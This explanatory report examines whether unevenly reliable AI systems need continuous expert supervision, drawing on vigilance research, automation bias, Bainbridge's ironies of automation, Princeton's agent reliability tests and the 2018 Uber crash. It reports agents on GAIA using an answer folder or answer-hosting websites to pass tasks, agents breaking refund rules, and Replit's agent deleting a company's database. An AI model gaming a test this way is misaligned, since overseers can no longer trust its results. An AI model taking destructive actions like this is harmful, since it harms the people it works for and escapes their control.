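# Whether AI Assistants That Usually Work but Fail Unpredictably Need Continuous Expert Supervision

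## What uneven reliability is and what supervision can do about it

An AI system has uneven reliability when it usually succeeds but its failures are hard to predict from how difficult or unusual an input looks. A program that transcribes interviews might transcribe a noisy recording correctly and then drop the word "not" from a clear one. Software that drives cars, writes code or reads medical scans can fail in the same way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a supervising "human in the loop" as a common recommendation in fields from healthcare to business software. How much that person can do depends on which inputs the system fails on as well as how many.

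Two programs might read invoices and enter the amounts into a company's accounts, each getting 900 out of 1,000 invoices right. The first makes all its mistakes on the 200 handwritten invoices, and gets half of those wrong. The second is equally likely to get any invoice wrong, whether the page is crisp or smudged. A clerk checking the first program needs to read only the 200 handwritten invoices, which contain all 100 errors. The company could also take handwriting out of the program's operating domain (the places, conditions or tasks in which its owners let it work) and do without the clerk. With the second program, any 200 invoices the clerk chooses will contain about 20 errors, so the clerk must read all 1,000 to see every error.

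The second program is the unevenly reliable one, and the company cannot tell from the 90% figure which of the two it has bought. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long tasks carried out by AI agents (systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as running commands), cites a measured case in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the work for one system and 29.6% for the other. Such a small difference in accuracy can hardly explain that gap. A plausible reason is that one system's errors were easier to pick out for review, and researchers now have formal measures of this property.

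### Three questions about supervision

Asking whether a system "needs an expert watching it" mixes three questions that can have different answers.

1. Is the system too risky to run alone? This depends on how often it fails, how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can undo it. A 1% error rate may be fine for sorting holiday photographs and intolerable for setting insulin doses.
2. Does a supervisor catch its failures? The detection rate is the share of a system's failures that its supervisor catches in time. The last two words matter, because a supervisor who notices a red light after the car has crossed the junction has caught nothing.
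3. Must the supervisor be an expert? *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) allows that anyone with the necessary skills could do the job, including people whose training covers AI failures and not the underlying task. Someone with no Finnish can see that a translation into Finnish is missing a paragraph. Only a reader of Finnish will see that a sentence now means the opposite.

A system can be too dangerous to run alone and also impossible for anyone to supervise effectively, in which case adding a supervisor leaves it about as dangerous as before. Yet people tend to assume that a "yes" to the first question means a "yes" to the other two.

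### Forms of oversight

Supervision comes in several forms, and the differences between them matter as much as the choice of person.

- Continuous supervision: a person watches the system while it works and must step in at any moment. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal does this for a learner.
- Per-action approval: the system stops before an action, and a person allows or refuses it. Some shop tills work this way, and will not issue a refund until a manager turns a key.
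- Review after the fact: a person checks finished work before anyone uses it, as an editor reads an article before it goes to print.
- Supervision by exception: the system runs alone, and a person acts only when the system, an automatic check or the person notices a problem. Nobody sits and watches a household boiler. Someone rings an engineer when the warning light comes on or the radiators go cold.

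These forms of supervision differ in what happens when the supervisor's attention lapses. Under continuous supervision, the system keeps acting, so a lapse of two seconds can be enough for an accident. Under per-action approval and review after the fact, the work waits until somebody responds, which removes the time pressure but leaves the risk that the person approves it without checking it properly. Supervision by exception requires the least attention, but it fails when something goes wrong and no alarm sounds.

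People already routinely check AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

### The vigilance decrement

The experimental study of how well people keep watch began with the search for German submarines in the Second World War. British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay while radar observers looked for blips from U-boats. The observers had extensive training and strong reasons to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch, according to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

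Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's Clock Test, in which a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one every second, but skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Participants had only to report the skips. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but the break restored it fully.

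Researchers call this fall in the detection of rare events over time the vigilance decrement. Shalev describes the drop as drastic, while the National Academies put it at about 10% after half an hour, with a slower decline afterwards. The size varies with the task. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from roughly 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

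Telling people to concentrate does little. Mackworth warned one group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but the warning made no difference. A telephone message urging participants to try harder sharply improved their performance, but *The vigilance decrement* counts the call as an interruption, and interruptions help, as do breaks and feedback on performance.

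Later experiments had mixed results. When observers had to monitor three displays at once, one researcher found that performance declined from the first signal. Others had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though the observers missed many signals throughout. The National Academies call the effect of complexity perplexing. The effect of frequency is more consistent, and people detect a larger share of signals when signals come more often. Mackworth's skips came 36 times an hour, whereas someone supervising a good AI system may wait days for a single failure.

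Psychologists still disagree about what declines. They often analyse these experiments with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell a signal from a non-signal) from the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before reporting one). In some experiments, sensitivity fell during a watch. In others, it held steady but people became more reluctant to report, perhaps because they had learned how rare real signals were. A third possibility is that people sometimes stop looking. A supervisor in a car could fail in any of these ways. They might not notice the car drifting towards the kerb, might notice but wait because the car has always corrected itself before, or might be looking out of the side window.

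### Rare targets are easier to miss

Besides tiredness and boredom, rarity also causes misses, even when people can look for as long as they like. Most laboratory studies of visual search had put a target in half or all of the displays. In 2005, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made targets rare, and searchers missed a much larger share of them. This report calls that increase the rarity effect.

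Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether experts at work miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary caseload of 14 specialist radiologists at an urban hospital. They added the cases slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

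The two settings differed in more than rarity, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues point out that this difference should, if anything, have made them more careful in the clinic, and that the pattern matches other experiments on rarity. The radiologists had 5 to 30 years of experience, so expertise does not eliminate the effect.

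Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, but found that planting known targets worked. Their participants searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T through the session, and told people after each one where it was, people found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. Airports already do something similar, projecting images of fictitious weapons into scans of passengers' bags to train and monitor screeners, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the output of AI agents.

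However, when Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, planting mainly helped with the letter they had planted more often. Planted errors should therefore help a supervisor find failures that resemble them. When reliability is uneven, though, people may not know in advance what the failures will look like, and so may not know which errors to plant.

### Automation bias

Unlike the watchers discussed so far, who were looking for events in the world, a supervisor of an AI system usually sees the world through the system's own output. This introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

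*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked through a simplified flight simulation. They kept a marker on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons in response to 100 events. Half had an automatic aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

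The aid normally announced events, but it did not announce six of the 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (a detection rate of about 59%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (about 97%). On another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradicted. Students followed the wrong instruction on an average of 3.92 of these events, and only one student never followed it.

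The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain the result. They supervised it poorly, but it still improved their total score from about 84 correct responses to about 89. Because they were undergraduates in a laboratory who also had to keep up a demanding tracking task, the exact percentages should not be applied to pilots or doctors.

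Users' caution fades quickly after an AI agent fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that users more often caught a silent defect in an agent's work when it came straight after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank if the agent did one thing correctly in between. A system that is right nine times in ten will often reassure its supervisor in this way.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Lisanne Bainbridge brought together several of these problems before modern AI existed. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

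Bainbridge thought both jobs were close to unworkable. Citing Mackworth, she concluded that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. The arrangement is also awkward because the plant's owners installed the controller because they thought it did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it. When a computer applies fully specified rules faster than a person can, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

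Taking over is also hard, because someone who has been watching a controller has much less feel for what the plant is doing than manual operators had, who used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. The person watching may also have lost some skill through disuse, and must act just when something unusual is happening. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most investment in training their human operators.

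She recommended that systems "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is too late to control. If stopping is cheap and simple, the system should stop itself. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. Such a system is too risky to run alone, and a human supervisor can't help.

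The paper bases its argument on other people's experiments and on experience in industrial plants, and one part of it applies poorly to current AI. Bainbridge had in mind computers that followed rules someone had written down. Language models don't work that way, and some of their mistakes are ones that any attentive person would easily spot. Checking a given output can therefore be easier than she supposed, although it is still just as hard to stay attentive through the many good outputs that come before a bad one.

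Mitchell and colleagues extend her argument to AI agents, which produce plans, commands and text faster than users can read them. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. The older research gives the objection some support. The National Academies describe an experiment in which several hundred practice trials made a detection task automatic and removed the decrement. But that kind of practice needs a target that people can learn to recognise, which unforeseeable failures do not provide.

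### The arithmetic of supervision

A few lines of algebra show how these findings interact. Let N be the number of tasks, p the system's failure rate and d the detection rate. The system fails N × p times. The supervisor catches N × p × d of those failures, and N × p × (1 − d) go undetected. Supervision pays when

N × p × d × (harm per failure) > cost of supervision.

The experiments suggest that d tends to fall as p falls, because failures become rarer and the supervisor has more reason to trust the system. The illustrative numbers below assume that the system improves tenfold while its supervisor becomes a third as effective.

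| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate (p) | 10% | 1% |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 20% |
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Failures caught | 60 | 2 |
| Failures undetected | 40 | 8 |

Undetected failures drop from 40 to 8, so the system is much safer. The supervisor now catches 2 failures instead of 60 for the same hours of work. Without a supervisor, the improved system would let through 10 failures, far fewer than the 40 the old system let through with supervision.

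A smaller improvement in the system can instead increase the number of undetected failures. Suppose the failure rate falls only to 6% and the detection rate still drops to 20%. There are now 60 failures, of which the supervisor catches 12 and misses 48, up from the original 40.

Whether catching 2 failures is worth paying for depends on how much harm each would do. If supervising 1,000 tasks costs $1,000, supervision breaks even at about $17 of harm per failure caught before the improvement and $500 after it. Most invoice errors do less harm than $500, so the company should now give the clerk other work. If a failure can kill someone, the harm far exceeds $500, and supervision is still worth paying for even if the supervisor misses 8 failures out of 10. But supervision that more than breaks even is only better than doing nothing, and another use of the money may be better still. If the same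 $1,000 would buy an automatic check that catches half the failures, it would stop 5 instead of 2.

The same scheme applies to the invoice programs. The first program's clerk needs to read only the handwritten invoices, a fifth of the total. Half of those are wrong, compared with a tenth of the invoices the second program's clerk has to read. Because of the rarity effect, the first clerk should also catch a larger share of the errors.

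The formula treats all failures as equally harmful, and it ignores false alarms and the damage a supervisor can do by intervening wrongly. The hardest number to measure is d, because a test packed with failures will overstate it. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists caught 88% of the cancers in the laboratory but 70% in the clinic. The researchers measured the clinical rate by adding known cases to real work slowly enough that nobody reported recognising them, and they suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits.

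## The Princeton tests of how predictably AI agents fail

A company choosing between the two invoice programs would need a test that measures more than accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University ran AI agents on the same tasks several times, reworded the instructions, made the tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Their results only partly support the premise that agents fail unpredictably. Agents often got different results when they repeated a task, and some newer ones were barely better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But agents failed more often on harder tasks, so some of their failures are predictable.

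### How the tests worked

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with known answers). GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent works at an airline's customer service desk, where it talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The agent passes a task only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

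Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google shows Gemini 2.5 Pro getting 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the clean ones. Its confidence also matched its results more closely on the clean tasks, because a model that is confidently right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. In GAIA, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents had access to a folder containing the answers, and some went straight to websites that hosted them. The team blocked both routes before the final round.

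The plan was to run each task five times under identical conditions. The team then repeated the tasks with changes:

- Five paraphrases of each instruction imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Data arrived in a new format, so that "14:00" might become "2:00 PM".

After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

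The team calculated twelve metrics from these runs, in four groups. Consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time, with similar steps and at a similar cost. Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, measures how often an agent breaks a rule, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and how severe the violations are.

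The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues reason that including safety in the average would obscure rare disasters, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well. They recommend treating any fall in safety as a hard constraint.

Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, then subtracting the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows violations in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6. The safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96, which sounds reassuring even though the agent broke a rule in about one task in 16.

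### Measuring consistency

Let p be the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², and an agent's score is the mean over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of the results and 4p(1 − p) is that variance as a fraction of its maximum.

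Suppose two agents are both 90% accurate. The first always fails on the same tenth of tasks and succeeds on the rest, so p is either 0 or 1 and every task scores 1. The second has a 10% chance of failing each attempt at any task, so p is always 0.9 and every task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

| | Always fails the same tenth | Fails at random a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
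| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Tasks with five successes in five attempts | 90% | 59% |
| Tasks with at least one success in five attempts | 90% | 99.999% |

The last row shows that inconsistency is an advantage when a program can check whether a result is correct. The second agent can then retry the tasks it fails, and after three attempts only about one task in 1,000 remains unsolved. The first agent fails the same tenth of tasks however often it tries. Without a check, the first agent is easier to manage, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

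That only works for tasks someone has already tried. The owner cannot tell whether a new task belongs to the failing tenth unless the tasks in that tenth have something visible in common. Even a perfectly consistent agent can therefore fail on some tasks in ways that are repeatable but hard to foresee.

Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but consistency still partly depends on it. For an agent with accuracy a, the lowest possible consistency is (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent that almost always succeeds or almost always fails has to be consistent, because few of its runs can differ from the rest.

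Running each task only five times also inflates the scores of erratic agents. The second agent will often succeed five times in a row by luck, so it would score 0.71 on average instead of 0.64. The team also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the settings allowed, so ordinary users may see more variation than the team did.

An earlier version of the consistency formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded half the time. Four outside readers independently spotted the error. The corrected formula gives four successes out of five a score of 0.36. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first results, gives a range of 30% to 75% for consistency, which is too low because it predates the correction.

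### What improved and what did not

The table compares two pairs of older and newer models. Its figures come from the *Provider* page, Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the τ-bench page for GPT-5.5, and Princeton University's page for that model's predecessor, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
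|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
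| τ-bench | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Calibration measures whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent says it is 80% confident on 100 tasks, about 80 should succeed. A score of 0.79 means that stated confidence and actual success differ by 21 percentage points on average. Calibration improved in all four comparisons. The change since 2024 is larger. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 0.33 for that model. Most calibration errors are overconfidence, though Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

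Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The score is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Rabanser and colleagues report no noticeable improvement on GAIA, where Gemini Flash fell from 0.77 to 0.57. They say discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench. GPT's did, but Gemini Flash's stayed close to chance, and Google's larger Pro model fell from 0.67 to 0.57.

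An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate badly between its successes and failures. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which work to check.

Discrimination is the more useful of the two for a supervisor. Suppose an agent gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right, and a reviewer has time to check only 200 answers. Checking 200 at random would find about 40 of the 200 errors. If the agent's confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves with equal spread, checking the 200 least confident answers would find about 94 errors at a discrimination of 0.77, but only about 52 at 0.57. Gemini's newer model makes far fewer errors, but its stated confidence is much less useful for finding the ones that remain.

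Consistency rose in all four comparisons, which seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that it has improved little. This is partly because the oldest models were consistent only in that they usually failed. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, had a consistency of 0.84 on GAIA with 12.9% accuracy, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same consistency with 79.2% accuracy. A trend line through all 15 models therefore understates the progress among capable ones. GPT-5.5 is more worrying, because it nearly doubled its predecessor's accuracy on GAIA while its consistency barely rose, from 0.58 to 0.60.

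Small differences on τ-bench mean very little. These scores appear to come from three runs of 26 tasks, since 62 successes out of 78 attempts rounds to 79.5%, and no whole number of successes in five runs, or 130 attempts, does. If so, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so the whole improvement in consistency is a difference of one task.

Newer models broke rules much less often. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the violations, so the exact rates depend partly on its reliability.

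Agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but handled reworded questions less well. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 97% of its accuracy when tools failed but only 69% when users reworded the question. Its successor kept 100% and 88%, respectively.

These results complicate the paper's main conclusion that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The two are on different scales, so comparing their slopes is less informative than it appears. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum in 2024, so the overall score had less room to rise. The evidence for specific weaknesses, such as GPT-5.5's consistency and Gemini's discrimination on GAIA, is stronger than the evidence that reliability lags in general.

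Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of well-known failures, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database. But they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards and did not run the tests on those systems.

### Models the tests have not covered

The newest model tested is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The team says it did not have a chance to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. The tests also don't include Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since released, or OpenAI's GPT-6 models. The tracker still listed the same 15 models in late November 2026.

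Anthropic advertises Opus 4.8's consistency on long-running tasks, but running the same task several times would be better evidence than a product description. The Princeton scores are for agents from the first half of 2026 and earlier, and newer models may no longer have some of these weaknesses.

### Whether difficulty predicts failure

The Princeton metrics measure whether an agent repeats its results and whether it can spot its own failures, but they don't directly measure whether a person could look at a task and predict that the agent will fail. On GAIA, accuracy fell as the questions got harder, so difficulty is some guide to when an agent will fail.

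In an older study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several families of language models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. They compared the models' errors with how difficult people expected each question to be. The models made more errors on harder questions, but they also made errors at every level of easy questions, so users could not avoid errors by sticking to simple requests.

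The study also found that earlier models often avoided questions they could not answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. When people checked the answers, they accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong ones as correct. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date, and current models may not fail at the same sums. The study still shows how a model can become more accurate overall without becoming safe to rely on for easy tasks.

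The phrase "jagged frontier" for this pattern comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, did business tasks. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as coming up with ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. On another task, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, about 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

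The researchers designed the second task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the experiment cannot show how often such tasks come up at work. It does show that trained professionals can repeat a model's mistake that they would probably have avoided alone. Both tasks looked like ordinary consulting work, with no obvious sign of which one the model would handle badly.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI agents are still good at some tasks and poor at others, but that some of these strengths and weaknesses can be identified. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported on the research tasks that OpenAI staff hand to AI agents. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves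 models to users.

A manager who knows these figures can plan supervision around them, much as the invoice company could send its clerk only the handwritten invoices. Out of 100 tasks of each kind, about 75 coding tasks and 21 monitoring tasks will fail. Someone should probably check all the code. Monitoring is harder to supervise because knowing the type of task doesn't help the manager predict which 21 will fail.

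### Whether enough accuracy makes predictability irrelevant

One objection is that unpredictable failures stop mattering once they are rare enough. A perfectly accurate agent is perfectly consistent and has no failures to predict.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for agents with near-perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from that level. They say in their blog post that high-stakes unattended work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% ("three nines" to "five nines") before reliability "becomes a non-issue", and that they don't think agents based on language models are on track to get there.

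The first part of the reply is right about the direction but vague about the number. Three nines (99.9%) allows a hundred times as many failures as five nines (99.999%), and the paper does not derive either figure. An agent that issues 10,000 refunds a day at 99.9% accuracy gets 10 wrong. If each mistake costs $5, the loss is $50 a day and nobody needs to watch. If a mistake could kill someone, even one every ten days, the rate at 99.999%, might be too many.

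Long tasks raise the requirement further, because errors accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes only 82% of jobs. At 99.9% per step, it completes 98%. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs its mistakes, though real agents sometimes do.

It is harder to judge whether agents are on track. The best accuracy in the Google results was 82.1%, on τ-bench, so those agents had not yet reached one nine (90%). Twenty-six tasks are also too few to demonstrate three nines (99.9%). Developers of driverless cars face the same problem on a much larger scale when they try to prove low failure rates from road miles.

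Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work on Tesla's driver-assistance software, has made a related argument based on that work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress as a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He estimated that his team gained two or three nines in about five years at Tesla. Rabanser and colleagues likewise expect the step from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

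Forecasts depend heavily on whether failure rates follow this pattern or a straight line. Gemini Flash's failure rate on GAIA fell from 53.3% to 20.8% in the 13 months between versions 2.5 and 3.5. If it kept falling by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach zero in about eight more months. If it kept falling by the same proportion each month, it would take about six years to reach 0.1% (three nines) and more than eleven to reach 0.001% (five nines). Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight line fitted to their overall score would take agents to 100% reliability in three years, which they consider implausible.

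The second forecast is crude too, since it uses two models and one benchmark. Karpathy's rule also concerns work, which does not translate directly into time. If AI speeds up AI research, each nine could arrive sooner than the last. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks from 23% to 46% in seven months, although their failure rate fell by less than a third, from 77% to 54%.

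The analogy with driving is also limited because an agent writing code can often retry after a mistake, while a car cannot. Tests may reject a bad attempt before anyone uses it. With three attempts, the 90% accurate agent that fails at random goes from one nine to three (99.9%) without any improvement in the model. Karpathy argues that serious software resembles driving because a single mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people. That is true of mistakes the tests miss, so his argument is strongest where nobody can check a result automatically or undo it.

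Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two uses for agents that have not yet reached the necessary accuracy. In automation, the agent's output takes effect directly, while in augmentation, a person reviews it first. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable on its own. They describe the reviewer as a backstop for the agent's failures. However, their experiments did not include any reviewers, and the people who checked answers in Zhou and colleagues' study let through a substantial share of the wrong ones.

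## The 2018 Uber test car crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car continuously, but she spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government.

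Uber had trained the operator for three weeks, and its course taught operators to watch for jaywalkers, partly by sending motorised dummies across a test track. She had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the software driving, had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance reward a few months before the crash. The NTSB ruled out inexperience, fatigue, intoxication and ignorance of the software as factors.

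### The last six seconds

The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet ahead. The timeline below combines the final report with the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which covers the software. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
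| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
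| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; detects an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

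### A pedestrian the software did not expect

The software used an object's type and previous positions to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's earlier movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

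Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. She was crossing the road throughout those 5.6 seconds, and uninterrupted tracking would have shown where she was heading.

Uber could have foreseen this. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company could have programmed the software to account for jaywalkers, as it later did, or limited the cars to slower roads. But an operator looking through the windscreen could not tell which jaywalker the software would fail to handle, so to her the car was unevenly reliable.

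### The operator as the emergency brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then followed three steps:

1. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator.
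2. If the hazard remained and braking within those limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It did not brake hard to soften the impact.

Uber introduced the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The worry was reasonable, since Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might make technical sense, but criticised Uber for combining it with a system designed not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

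The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever the self-driving software was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted. Once the software could no longer avoid a collision within its limits, only the operator could stop the car quickly.

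The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. The operator had shown she could respond to an alert when she had enough time. Nineteen minutes earlier, the car had sounded one because the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

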